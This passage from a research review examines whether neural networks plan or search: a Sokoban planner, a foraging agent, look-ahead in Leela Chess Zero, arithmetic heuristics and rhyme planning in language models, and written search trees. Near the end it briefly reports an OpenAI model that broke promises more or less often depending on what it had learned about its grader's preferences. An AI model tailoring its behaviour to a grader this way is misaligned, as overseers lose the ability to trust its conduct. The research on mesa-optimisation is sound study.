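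*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* argues instead that the activations in the path channels act as a value function. Targets supply positive values, obstacles supply negative ones, the extension kernels spread both, and the winner-takes-all mechanism selects the strongest path. On this basis, the researchers call the network a mesa-optimiser and say it settles whether such agents exist.

The claim is reasonable if an objective can be spread across the weights that build a plan, but it does not fit the 2019 definition well because that definition requires an explicitly represented objective. The same activation marks a square as part of a path and determines how strongly that path competes with others, so no separate part of the network scores finished plans. The paper also reports that tiny changes, such as moving the agent by one square, can alter which plan the network chooses for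 no apparent reason. This would be less likely if the network evaluated whole plans.

The closest thing to an explicit goal in the network is its record of where the targets are, held mainly in eight channels. This record makes the network retargetable to a limited extent. The network can plan for new arrangements of boxes and targets, and Bush and colleagues found that it formed workable plans with five or six boxes, though it had trained with four. It also drew routes from boxes to targets when they removed the agent from the board. But the goal in all these tasks is to push boxes onto targets. Keeping boxes away from targets would probably require different weights, because the kernels that start paths already encode targets as places to push boxes to.

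The network's planning is best described as a search built from local learned rules. Each extension kernel behaves much like a context-triggered subroutine, extending a path if a neighbouring square is already on it. Unlike agent A's rules on the cheese grid, these rules act on a plan before the agent moves, and applying them repeatedly lets the network explore, abandon and choose among routes. Finding context-triggered computations in a network is therefore not evidence against search, since the search may be built from them. Even if a network does search, it may have no single component where a developer could read or replace the goal.

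The account doesn't yet explain what determines when the network leaves one box to work on another, which is also part of planning a level. The detailed circuit analysis covers only this architecture and this game.

### A foraging agent with a memory

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) studied planning mainly by observing the agent's behavior, with methods that biologists use on animals. In their game, ForageWorld, the agent sees only a 9×11 window of a 96×96 arena. The agent has to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators. Food runs out locally, so it must leave a patch and return later. Like the DRC, the agent is a recurrent network trained without a world model, but its memory is not laid out as a map.

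In a new arena, the agent first walked in widening loops around its starting point. It then took direct routes back to food patches it had already visited. It preferred patches where it had eaten less often and avoided those where it had met more predators. A version without recurrent memory did much worse.

The agent evidently remembers places and weighs several factors when choosing among them. It could do this without comparing plans, by giving each remembered patch a level of attraction and walking toward the most attractive one. Simmons-Edler and colleagues call the behaviour "planning-like", which is appropriately cautious.

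They also trained decoders to predict the agent's past and future positions from its memory. As with agent A on the diagonal, accurately predicting where an agent will go doesn't necessarily mean that it has a plan. Some versions of the agent were given extra training to output their own position. Removing this training hurt performance in large arenas but not in small ones, so the agent's skill at long-distance navigation came partly from a map-like signal that its designers chose to train.

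## A chess network whose look-ahead can be overruled

The Sokoban planner had no hand-written search to help it, but chess engines usually do. Leela Chess Zero, the strongest engine built around a neural network, combines its network with a tree search, which tries out continuations and evaluates the resulting positions. The engine's foresight might come entirely from this search, so researchers switch it off and have the network choose a move in one forward pass through its layers. Even then, a strong move doesn't prove that the network looked ahead. For example, a knight that attacks two pieces at once is often well placed, and a network can recognise that pattern from the current board.

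### What the tree search adds

Leela's network has a policy head, which gives each legal move a probability, and a value head, which estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (first posted in 2025, revised in 2026), give the rule that connects them in the tree search. At each position, the search follows the move *a* with the highest

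*Q*(*a*) + *c* *P*(*a*) √*N* / (1 + *N*(*a*)).

*Q*(*a*) is the average value found so far after that move, between −1 and 1, and *P*(*a*) is the move's probability from the policy head. *N*(*a*) is the number of earlier visits to the move, *N* is the number of visits to all moves from that position, and *c* sets the weight given to exploration. Suppose *c* is 1.7 and the search has made 100 visits. A move with probability 0.37 and 60 visits gets a bonus of 0.10, while an unvisited move with probability 0.06 gets 1.02. The search will soon try the unvisited move unless its provisional value is much worse.

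The engine plays the move its search visited most, and training adjusts the policy head to predict the visit counts. The network learns to predict in one pass the result of a search over hundreds of positions. Look-ahead inside the network would improve these predictions, so training can favor it even though programmers have already supplied a search outside the network.

### Traces of future moves

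Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied a 15-layer Leela transformer that keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. The network's score for a move depends only on the final activations for the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. They guessed that the network would also store future moves in the activations for the squares involved.

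The researchers began with 900,000 puzzles from the website Lichess, each with one winning move and a known best line. Each player's turn counts as a move, so the third move is the solver's second. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn takes it, and a rook gives checkmate on h4. The researchers discarded puzzles that a weaker Leela network could solve, because rules of thumb might be enough for those. They also discarded puzzles that the full network got wrong, which left about 22,500.

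This selection deliberately favours look-ahead, so the results don't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions. It also favours sacrifices. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original puzzles. The effects were weaker in the selected puzzles where the reply lands elsewhere.

For activation patching, the researchers made small changes to the board, such as removing a piece, that altered the full network's choice but hardly affected the weaker network. They then copied activations from the altered board into the original run, one square and one layer at a time. In layer 10, patching the landing square of the third move reduced the log odds of the correct move, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the landing squares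 of the first and third moves, the most influential square in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 37%.

One attention head, L12H12, often carries information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. Setting this link to zero, one of about 1.5 million attention values in the network, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 links together had a much smaller effect.

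Other heads connect squares the way a particular piece moves. If the third move is by a rook, the "rook heads" could carry information about what the rook would attack from its new square. When Jenner and colleagues blocked this information in the heads that matched the piece, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. This is especially good evidence of look-ahead because it concerns the consequences of a future move as well as its location.

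A probe given the first move's landing square predicted where the third move would land with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe was only 15% accurate on a network with random weights, so most of the accuracy came from what the trained network had learned.

### Longer lines and rival moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves and grouped puzzles by which moves land on the same square. Patching the fifth move's landing square had a strong effect when the opponent captures the first two pieces the solver moves, each where it lands, and the fifth move goes to a different square. It had hardly any effect when the fifth move instead captures the piece the opponent just moved. The seventh move seems near the network's limit, since patching its landing square had only small effects and probes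 for it were not much better than probes on a random network.

A given pattern of landing squares tended to have a similar effect early or late in a line, so the mechanism is partly reusable. But head L12H12 mattered more in lines that end in checkmate, while head L12H17 mattered more in other lines. Leela's look-ahead seems to depend on several components that respond to different kinds of position. Cruz acknowledges that the results can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

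A network can represent one good line without comparing plans. On the cheese grid, an agent could recognise the gap in a wall and work out the whole route through it without considering any other crossing. Jenner and colleagues say they studied a single line and did not test whether the network compares lines.

Cruz tested 609 puzzles in which the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and was confident about how both lines would continue. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the first move of the other more likely. Both continuations therefore influence the choice, but the result doesn't require a component that compares the two lines. The probabilities of all moves must add up to 1, so making one move less likely makes others more likely.

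In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that a newer Leela network computes its leading moves largely in parallel. They broke its layers into simpler features and identified those that most affected each of the top two moves. On average, the two sets shared only 7% of their combined features. In positions where the network clearly preferred one move, removing a feature changed later features for the same move by an average of 67%, but features for the rival move by only 2%.

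Leela therefore seems to build up a score for each candidate move mostly separately, then compare the scores at the final output. This could still be search over plans if every score reflected where its move leads. The three studies provide evidence of this for some winning lines and some pairs of rival moves, but not for all the moves the network scores.

### Puzzles the network solves and then forgets

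Sandmann and colleagues used the logit lens to examine the same network as Jenner and colleagues. They set the outputs of later layers to zero and passed the remaining activations to the policy head, which showed what the network would play without those layers. In a tournament between these truncated versions and the full network, the Elo rating rose from 351 before the first layer to 1,670 at the second-to-last layer and 2,268 for the full network.

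Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" if the correct move was the network's top choice at an earlier layer but not in the final output. Using otherwise the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. They kept only puzzles in which the full network gave each of the solver's later moves a probability above 50% once play had reached it, so the network could finish the winning line even though it did not choose the first move. About 46% of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate, and about half of those take the solver only two moves.

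One of these mates in two starts with the queen capturing a piece on f1. The probability of this move rose from 60% to 88% at layer 12, which contains L12H12, then fell to 31% at the next layer and 6% in the final output. The network preferred a quiet queen move to c8, at 37%. Yet its value head gave the solver a 99.8% chance of winning after the capture and 0.3% after the quiet move.

The capture already had a 46% probability after the first layer. Early layers often favour captures, so a winning sacrifice that captures a piece can rank first before look-ahead has affected the choice. An early correct answer therefore does not show that the network worked out the solution.

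### Whether look-ahead still operates

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles. The network no longer chooses the correct move in these puzzles but still gives it some probability, which disrupting look-ahead should reduce further. In the mate in two, zeroing the single link in L12H12 reduced the capture's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. Across the forgotten puzzles, patching showed the same progression from the third move's landing square to the first's as in solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. Probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

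To estimate how often look-ahead was present, the researchers compared patching the third move's landing square with patching random squares. They counted look-ahead as present if patching the landing square had a larger effect than 95% of the random patches. It was present in 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles they could test this way.

Showing that the early solution depended on look-ahead was harder. The researchers tested 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move was still the top choice at the penultimate layer. Cutting the L12H12 link displaced that move from the top in 29.9% of the puzzles, whereas cutting all the head's other links did so in 9.8%. When they also cut the corresponding link in a head that partly backs up L12H12, the figure rose to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% for a control that cut one other link in each head.

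These figures are lower bounds because the information may also travel by other routes. They show that look-ahead produced many of the solutions that the network later abandoned. In the remaining puzzles, look-ahead may have been active without being decisive, and the correct move could have ranked first because of simpler preferences for checks and captures.

### How caution overrides the solution

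The correct first move is a check in 76.9% of forgotten puzzles, and 87.3% of the winning lines involve a sacrifice. The network instead chooses a quiet move in 68.3% of these puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the cause was learned priors, general tendencies that usually help but are wrong in these positions. These priors are in effect heuristics, because they make the network favour a type of move without calculating where it leads in that position.

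To measure such tendencies, they used scores for king safety, threats and similar concepts from Stockfish 8, an older chess engine with hand-written evaluation rules. For each layer, they calculated

Σ π(*m*) [*c*(*s*ₘ) − *c*(*s*)],

where π(*m*) is the layer's probability for move *m*, and *c*(*s*) and *c*(*s*ₘ) are a concept's scores before and after the move. The sum is the change in that concept to expect from the layer's choices. Late layers shifted toward protecting their own king and reducing the opponent's threats, and away from making threats.

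The researchers then steered the network to put less emphasis on the opponent's threats. Steering at layer 13 recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles not used to choose the steering strength. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network solved 519 that the original had failed and failed 129 that the original had solved. Random steering vectors had a much smaller effect.

This is good evidence that caution contributes to the override, but steering also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved without it, so it must do more than uncover solutions the network had already found. Lichess puzzles reward forcing play, so making the network bolder would help with many of them whether or not the network was overriding a solution. The results of steering at layer 2 instead fit the override explanation better. The correct moves recovered this way gained about three quarters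 of their extra log odds in the final layer, which normally pushes such moves down.

They also considered whether the network was reproducing its training targets. To check, they took every forgotten puzzle and ran the self-play search that generates those targets. On average, 93.1% of the visits went to the correct move, which was the most visited in 99.4% of puzzles. If these positions had appeared in training, the target would have favoured the solution. The network probably learned its caution from more typical positions, where it is useful.

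Lin and colleagues describe a similar case in the newer network. White can checkmate at once by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of 28.8% and ranked a pawn capture higher. Removing one feature that registers White's pawn on g2, which plays no part in the checkmate, raised the probability to 90.6%. The researchers attribute the mistake to too much weight on defence. They chose this position for a case study, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs, but it suggests that more than one Leela network has this conflict.

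### Containing a search mechanism and being governed by it

Look-ahead can strongly favour a move in Leela, but the final choice also depends on everything else that affects the scores. Finding look-ahead inside the network is therefore not enough to establish what governs its behaviour. A researcher who had traced only the look-ahead heads would wrongly predict that Leela would take the mate in two, and someone who saw only the quiet queen move might wrongly conclude that the network could not find the mate.

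To find out what governs the network's behaviour, researchers need to know how often and in which situations disabling look-ahead changes the final move. The puzzle experiments provide this information only for positions chosen to make look-ahead important. In an ordinary opening, the network might choose its move by a rule of thumb even if its look-ahead mechanism is active.

The final layer's influence also has benefits. The full network plays far better than the version that stops at the penultimate layer, which gets 23.3% of the solved puzzles wrong. A general preference for safety can suppress a winning sacrifice, but it can also keep the network from following a line it has wrongly judged promising. An agent that always followed its look-ahead would need that look-ahead to be reliable.

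Leela also shows that an evaluator can exist without controlling the choice of move. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value head rates the position after the correct move above the position after the network's preferred move. But this comparison requires someone to play both moves and run the network on the resulting positions. In the original position, the value head's average estimate of a win is just 21.6%. The policy head does not use the later evaluations in its single pass, much as the CoinRun agent did not use its critic to choose moves.

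The hand-written tree search supplies the missing connection by trying moves and passing the resulting positions to the value head. Sandmann and colleagues measured how often the engine, with this search, found the first move of a forgotten puzzle, using both the normal policy and one read from the penultimate layer.

| Search budget, in positions | Normal policy | Penultimate-layer policy |
|---|---|---|
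| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |

With a budget of one position, the engine plays the policy's top move, so the normal policy fails every forgotten puzzle by definition. With a budget of 800 positions and the same weights, the search corrects nearly all of these mistakes. The final layer's bias toward cautious moves still directs early visits away from the winning move, so the engine needs a larger budget to find it.

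## Language models: heuristics, hidden planning and written reasoning

Each pass of Leela's network produces a score for every legal move. A language model similarly scores every possible next token, which may be a word, word piece, number or punctuation mark. It picks one, adds it to the text and runs again. The model can plan within a single pass by looking ahead in its activations. Because each pass can read everything written so far, it can also write down candidate plans and compare them on later passes. Or it may do neither and still continue the text well by recognising patterns.

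### One subtraction, many small rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, investigated how four language models do simple arithmetic. They concentrated on Llama3-8B, which represents any whole number up to 1,000 as a single token. So given "226 − 68 =", it has to produce 158 in one step rather than digit by digit.

Activation patching showed that a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the minus sign to the last position of the prompt, where the MLPs of the middle and later layers build up the answer. (An MLP is the part of a transformer layer that processes each position separately.) A linear probe could read the right answer with high accuracy only at that position, and only from layer 16 on. When the researchers replaced every activation outside this circuit with its average, the model kept 96% of its performance, measured by the score of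 the correct answer.

Within each of these MLPs, about 200 neurons, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to get the arithmetic right. A neuron here is a single activation that raises the scores of certain outputs when it is high. The researchers plotted how strongly each neuron responded to every pair of numbers, and many of the plots showed simple patterns. One neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. The prompt 226 − 68 activates it, and 300 − 140 would too.

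Such crude rules can together yield an exact answer. Suppose four neurons fire on 226 − 68, and each adds 3 to the score of every number it favours. The first is the neuron just described, while the other three and the figure of 3 are invented for illustration.

| Candidate | 150 to 180 | Even | Ends in 8 | 140 to 160 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| 168 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
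| 148 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 156 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| 157 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 |

A language model gives each option a probability proportional to e^score. This gives 158 a probability of 58% among the numbers from 0 to 1,000. Without the fourth neuron, 158, 168 and 178 tie at about 10% each. None of the four neurons computes the answer, and no step tests a candidate by adding 68 to it.

Nikankin and colleagues defined types of heuristic by looking at such patterns, then assigned a neuron to a type if the prompts that most strongly activated it overlapped enough with the prompts the heuristic should cover. They classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each arithmetic operation this way. Some neurons respond to only one of the two numbers, for example when the first is even. These neurons often pass information to later layers instead of favouring particular answers.

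The 91% figure depends on categories that the researchers chose by eye, so the ablations are better evidence. Zeroing all the neurons of one type lowered the model's accuracy on the prompts that type covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other prompts. The loss should be partial if several heuristics contribute to each answer. For each prompt, the researchers also removed neurons belonging to the heuristics that fit it. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 of these neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined, starting with the earliest at which the model did arithmetic well. They found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier, more general method.

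The difference between a collection of heuristics and a general procedure is smaller than it sounds. An estimate that narrows the answer to ten consecutive numbers, together with the correct last digit, determines the answer to any subtraction, so a network that always computed both would never make a mistake. Llama3-8B does make mistakes. Nikankin and colleagues found that the prompts it got wrong had more matching neurons, on average, than the prompts it got right, but that these neurons added slightly less to the correct answer's score.

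Research on later models has not settled on one account. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) notes that some studies find heuristics or pattern recognition, while others find more structured pathways that handle particular digits or positions. Part of the disagreement may come from how models split numbers into tokens. Nikankin and colleagues warn that their conclusions might not hold for a model that splits numbers into single digits, since the methods people learn at school work digit by digit. The two descriptions can also overlap, because a neuron that responds to results ending in 8 would fit either.

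Neither answer would show search over plans, because column subtraction, like Gauss–Jordan elimination, doesn't compare alternatives. The arithmetic results do show that many context-triggered subroutines, each too crude to be right by itself, can together produce a skill that looks like calculation from outside.

### The carrot and the rabbit

Rhyme is a better test of planning, because the writer of a couplet has to end the second line on a rhyming word and choose earlier words that lead to it. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

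*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes what the Anthropic researchers found inside the model. Before the model had written any of the second line, some components of its activations at the line break represented "rabbit". Suppressing them made the model end the line with other rhymes, such as "habit", much more often, and the rest of the line changed to suit, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". The researchers could also make the model end on a word that didn't rhyme, such as "green", by inserting the representation of that word.

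The intervention changed both the final output and the steps leading to it, which a probe could not have shown. But Maar and colleagues point out that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one model whose weights are not public. The method also requires training a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to re-express the first one's activations as simpler features, which takes days on a powerful processor even for a model of modest size.

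The results also don't show that Haiku searched over plans. It represented a target word and wrote toward it, and the researchers could change the target. Haiku could have done this without comparing "rabbit" with "habit" by predicting how each line would turn out. It might have picked the more strongly associated word and then written toward it.

### Planning one word ahead

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turned the rabbit example into a definition of planning with two conditions. The model must have an internal representation of a later word or concept that causes it to produce that word, which they call forward planning. The representation must also cause the model to write a context in which the word fits, which they call backward planning.

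The definition excludes text that is merely predictable, such as 0, 2, 4, 6. A probe could read the later numbers in advance, just as it could read agent A's moves. The second condition is harder to meet. For example, while processing "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may prevent it from saying "Austin" later. But the model would have written "is" next whatever the capital was called, so "Austin" did not shape the context leading up to it.

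Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test requires looking only one word ahead. The prompt "Someone who handles financial records is" calls for "an accountant", so the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun. They tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always chose "a". Performance on cases requiring "an" improved smoothly with size, but only the largest model got more than 80% of them right. Ignorance of the noun can't fully explain the failures, because in a similar task about dogs leaving a group, models that could work out that one dog remained still wrote "there are 1 dog".

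The researchers used transcoders to find features for "accountant" that were active before the model wrote the article. Setting these features to zero made successful models less likely to write "an". Multiplying them by five in cases where a model had failed greatly improved its choice, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a", which is more common and which models write by default. The planned noun therefore matters mainly when it calls for "an".

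The researchers also tested whether an "accountant" feature might raise the score of "an" by coincidence, without any working backward. They boosted the feature while freezing all the others, so that it could affect the output only directly. Boosting then had a much weaker effect and harmed performance as often as it helped. The feature therefore seems to act largely through other features that choose the article. The model might still be treating "an accountant" as one long word, but Hanna and Ameisen argue that this is much less plausible for "is 1" in the sentence about dogs, where they found the same kind of mechanism.

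Couplets gave a different result. The 14-billion-parameter model completed them with an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. In the larger models, the researchers could trace how the rhyme is produced. These models write most of the second line with little planning. As they near the end of that line, features that detect the approaching line break make them attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the sound they have to match.

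They then weakened the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different one. In the larger models, this changed the final rhyme up to about 40% of the time, which met the first condition. To test the second, they took the line a steered model had written and the line it would have written without steering, deleted the last word of each, and asked the model to finish both while steering it toward the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme equally often in both, so the earlier words in the steered line had evidently done little to make that rhyme more likely.

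Some of the larger models were exceptions. They had features for a particular upcoming word that became active a little early, such as one for "night" before the phrase "in the night". Steering with such features in ordinary stories sometimes produced the whole phrase, more often in larger models. But these features appeared in only a small minority of couplets. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models learn to plan for one kind of task at a time, and seldom plan more than a few words ahead.

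They suggest that the training method may be the reason. During its initial training on text, a language model predicts each word from the real words before it. If it fails to predict "an" in preparation for "accountant", the training text supplies "an" anyway, and the model is penalized for only one wrong prediction. A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own output has to continue from the words it chose, which may put more pressure on it to plan. They did not test this hypothesis.

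### Who uses the line break

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) asked where in the text a model's activations carry the rhyme information and whether the model uses it there. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They used probes to predict the second line's rhyme from activations at the line break, before the model had begun that line. In the largest model of each family, these probes did clearly better than probes at the first word of the new line. The advantage generally grew with model size. On ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequency.

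To test whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui took pairs of first lines that differed only in their last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They copied activations from one run into the other and counted how often the second line then rhymed with the last word of the line the activations came from. In one patched run, the model wrote "and hoped that someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear". The table gives results for patching every layer at once.

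| Model | Patching the last word of line one | Patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B makes much use of the line break. In its early layers, patching the last word redirects the rhyme. Around layer 30, that stops working and patching the line break starts to work. Five attention heads carry most of the rhyme information from the word to the line break. In the other models, a probe can read the rhyme at the line break, but later computation still takes it from the original word. The exact percentages are uncertain because Ma and Rui used only five pairs of lines and the effect varied considerably between pairs, but this uncertainty is far too small to explain a gap between 67% and 2%.

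Maar and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, describing implicit planning as universal after steering 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They made steering vectors by contrasting first lines from two rhyme families, such as lines ending in "brick" or "sick" and those ending in "pain" or "rain". In one example, the first line describes a house built of "reddish brick". Gemma2 9B would normally end the second line with "every trick", but after steering it favoured "sun and rain".

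Their test of backward planning differs from Hanna and Ameisen's. They removed the first line and the last word of the finished second line, then had the model complete what was left. If the remaining words led naturally to the rhyme, the model should produce it again without any cue that the line should rhyme. Every model did so more often than chance. Lines written under steering led back to the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines led back to the old one.

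### Why the three studies differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts as a plan. In nearly all the models Maar and colleagues tested, steering worked well only at the last word of the first line. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Ma and Rui found the same line-break effect in Gemma3 27B and didn't test Gemma2, so the measurements agree. Maar and colleagues count the last-word effect as forward planning, whereas Ma and Rui take it to mean that the model is still using the word it has to rhyme with.

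Ma and Rui's reading is safer. Changing the representation of "brick" to that of "pain" would also redirect a model that generated its second line without regard to rhyme and used the earlier text to find a rhyme only at the final word. The case for planning therefore depends on how the change affects the words leading up to the final one.

The two tests differ in how sensitive they are on that question. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model toward the new rhyme while it completed the line. That push was so strong that a slightly helpful context would make little difference to the result. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the steering, so their test could detect even a slight lean in the wording. Their test has a different weakness, because rhyme and subject matter are correlated. A first line ending in "night" is likely to be about darkness, and a second line on the same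 subject is likely to mention dark things. "Night" or "light" is then a natural last word whether or not the model planned it. The steering vector could carry some of this meaning along with the sound.

The results for "a" and "an" are easier to reconcile. Maar and colleagues found that steering toward a noun changed the article in all 23 models, including small ones, while Hanna and Ameisen found that small models always wrote "a". Both can be true because a small model can have a mechanism that links the noun to the article, even if its own representation of the noun is too weak to change the article without steering.

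The experiments suggest that many models prepare for the next word or two, and that larger models do this more. Preparing a whole line is less common. Models also seem to differ in how they prepare, since Gemma-3-27B passes information about the rhyme to the line break and a much larger Llama model does not. None of the three studies tested whether a model considers several endings and picks one based on how well the line would work.

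### Search trees in written reasoning

A model that reasons in writing can list candidates, follow each one up and choose between them, which a single pass may not have room for. Many recent models learn to write such a chain of thought before answering. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined whether the written comparison determines the answer.

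They used four-in-a-row, played on a board with 4 rows and 9 columns. Two players take turns placing a piece on any empty square, and the first to get four in a row wins. This game probably appears much less often than chess in the models' training data, so they are less likely to be playing from memory. The researchers ran a tournament among 27 models and analysed 9,696 pieces of reasoning from the 14 whose full reasoning was available.

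Another language model, GPT-5, converted each text into a tree. The first level contains the moves that the player considered making, the second contains the replies it expected from the opponent, and so on. If the text considers two moves and mentions two possible replies to the first, the tree has two branches, and the first branch splits in two. The researchers told GPT-5 to include only moves that the text named. They found that its trees closely matched those that people had drawn from the same texts.

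Models that searched more won more games. The clearest evidence comes from GPT-OSS-120B, which built larger trees and won more at the higher of two reasoning effort levels, with identical weights. The gain seems to come from breadth, because search depth no longer predicted win rate once the researchers controlled for how many first moves a model considered. The models' average maximum depth was 1.78 moves, counting each player's turn as one, and no model averaged more than 3.48. Earlier researchers estimated depths of 4 to 6 moves for people, with better players searching deeper. The comparison is rough because they inferred the human trees from the moves people played.

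### Written look-ahead that the choice ignores

Chen and colleagues then compared several ways in which a player might get from a tree to a move. All of them use the same scoring rule *h*, which rewards central pieces and unblocked lines of two, three or four. The full-tree version scores the positions at the ends of the branches and works backward, assuming that each player picks the best move available. The myopic version scores only the position right after the player's own move. A third version mixes the two. For a position *s* in which the opponent moves next and can reach positions *s*′, it uses

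*V*(*s*) = (1 − γ) *h*(*s*) + γ min *V*(*s*′).

When γ is 0 this is the myopic version, and when γ is 1 it is the full-tree version.

Suppose move A leads to a position scoring 5, but the opponent's best reply lowers the score to −4. Move B leads to a position scoring 3, which the best reply lowers to 2. A player who uses the whole tree chooses B, while a myopic player chooses A even after writing down the reply that refutes it. With the mixed rule, A is worth 5 − 9γ and B is worth 3 − γ, so the player prefers A whenever γ is below 0.25.

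The myopic version predicted every language model's moves better than the full-tree version did. When only one of the two was right, it was the myopic version 1,236 times and the full-tree version 512 times. The best-fitting γ was close to zero for every model. In earlier research on people playing the same game, the full-tree version predicted their moves better.

The researchers also edited the reasoning of three models to test whether the text causes the move, since a good statistical fit doesn't show this. They deleted some paragraphs, let the model continue from the shortened text and recorded how often its move changed. Deleting only the concluding paragraphs, where the model confirms its decision, changed at most 2.1% of moves. The other deletions also removed these paragraphs, but had very different effects.

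| Also deleted | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything about the chosen move | 32.0% | 38.8% | 60.2% |
| Everything about the most discussed rejected move | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Only the deeper analysis of the chosen move | 4.1% | 2.5% | 4.5% |

The first row shows that the written reasoning affects the choice of move, but the models often found the same move again without it, perhaps from the opening paragraphs, which describe the board and its immediate threats. In the third row, the models could still read the paragraphs on the chosen move and its immediate consequences, and these were nearly enough to keep the decision stable. Restoring the deeper analysis as well reduced the changes by at most 2.1 percentage points.

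The second row is weaker evidence than it appears, because any sensible search would make the same choice after someone deleted an option it had already rejected. The third row also has a weakness, because a paragraph about a move's immediate consequences may contain a favourable verdict that the model reached by looking further ahead, and that verdict stays in the text when the deeper analysis is removed. However, the statistical fit doesn't depend on these deletions, and it supports the same conclusion.

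These models do search by the definitions discussed earlier, since they propose several moves, score each one and choose one that scores well. But they score moves using something close to a rule of thumb applied one move ahead, and deeper look-ahead has little effect on the choice, much as Leela can find a winning line and still choose a more cautious move. For models that considered only a few moves, the list of candidates also strongly predicted the move they played, so most of the decision had been made before they compared any moves.

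Chen and colleagues offer several explanations. Transformers may be bad at carrying values back through a tree spread across thousands of words. They may have learned to respond to obvious threats instead, and the models that gave more weight to the opponent's threats won more. Ignoring distant positions may also be sensible if a model often gets the board wrong several moves ahead. The study covers only one game and leaves out models that companies offer with only a summary of their reasoning, which include many of the strongest. A model trained specifically to benefit from deep look-ahead might use it.

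### Agents at work over several turns

An agent built on a language model alternates between reasoning, acting (for instance by running a program) and reading the result. *Do Agents Think Deeper?* (Cui and Luo, 2026) studied how such agents use their layers over a task. The researchers made a model skip one layer at a time and measured how much the later layers' contributions changed. In the first turn of a programming task, the effects were mostly small and local. By the fourth turn, skipping a layer changed the contributions of many later layers, and middle and deep layers that had mattered little at first had become important. The same pattern appeared in research tasks and work with tables.

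This suggests that long tasks draw on more of the network, but a large collection of heuristics could do so as easily as a planner. Some of the increase might also come from the text getting longer with every turn, because the measure records the largest change at any position, and more positions give more chances for a large change.

In all these experiments, the prompt or the game supplied the goal. Language models are unusually retargetable in this respect, since a user can replace the goal by typing a different one. The experiments don't show whether an agent also has aims of its own that stay the same across situations, as a single mesa-objective would, or whether different situations bring out different aims, as shard theory predicts.

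A change in behaviour does not by itself show that an agent's goal has changed. The OpenAI model that Højmark and colleagues tested became more or less likely to break its promise depending on what it had learned about its grader's preferences, but an agent with one fixed goal, such as the grader's approval, would do the same. To detect a change of goal, an experimenter would have to keep the model's beliefs about the grader the same and vary only the setting, for example by moving from a graded programming task to an ordinary conversation. If the grader's preferences then had less effect on the model's behaviour, that would be evidence for context-dependent aims. Even then, the agent might search over plans in both settings but score them differently.

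### Reasoning without writing it down

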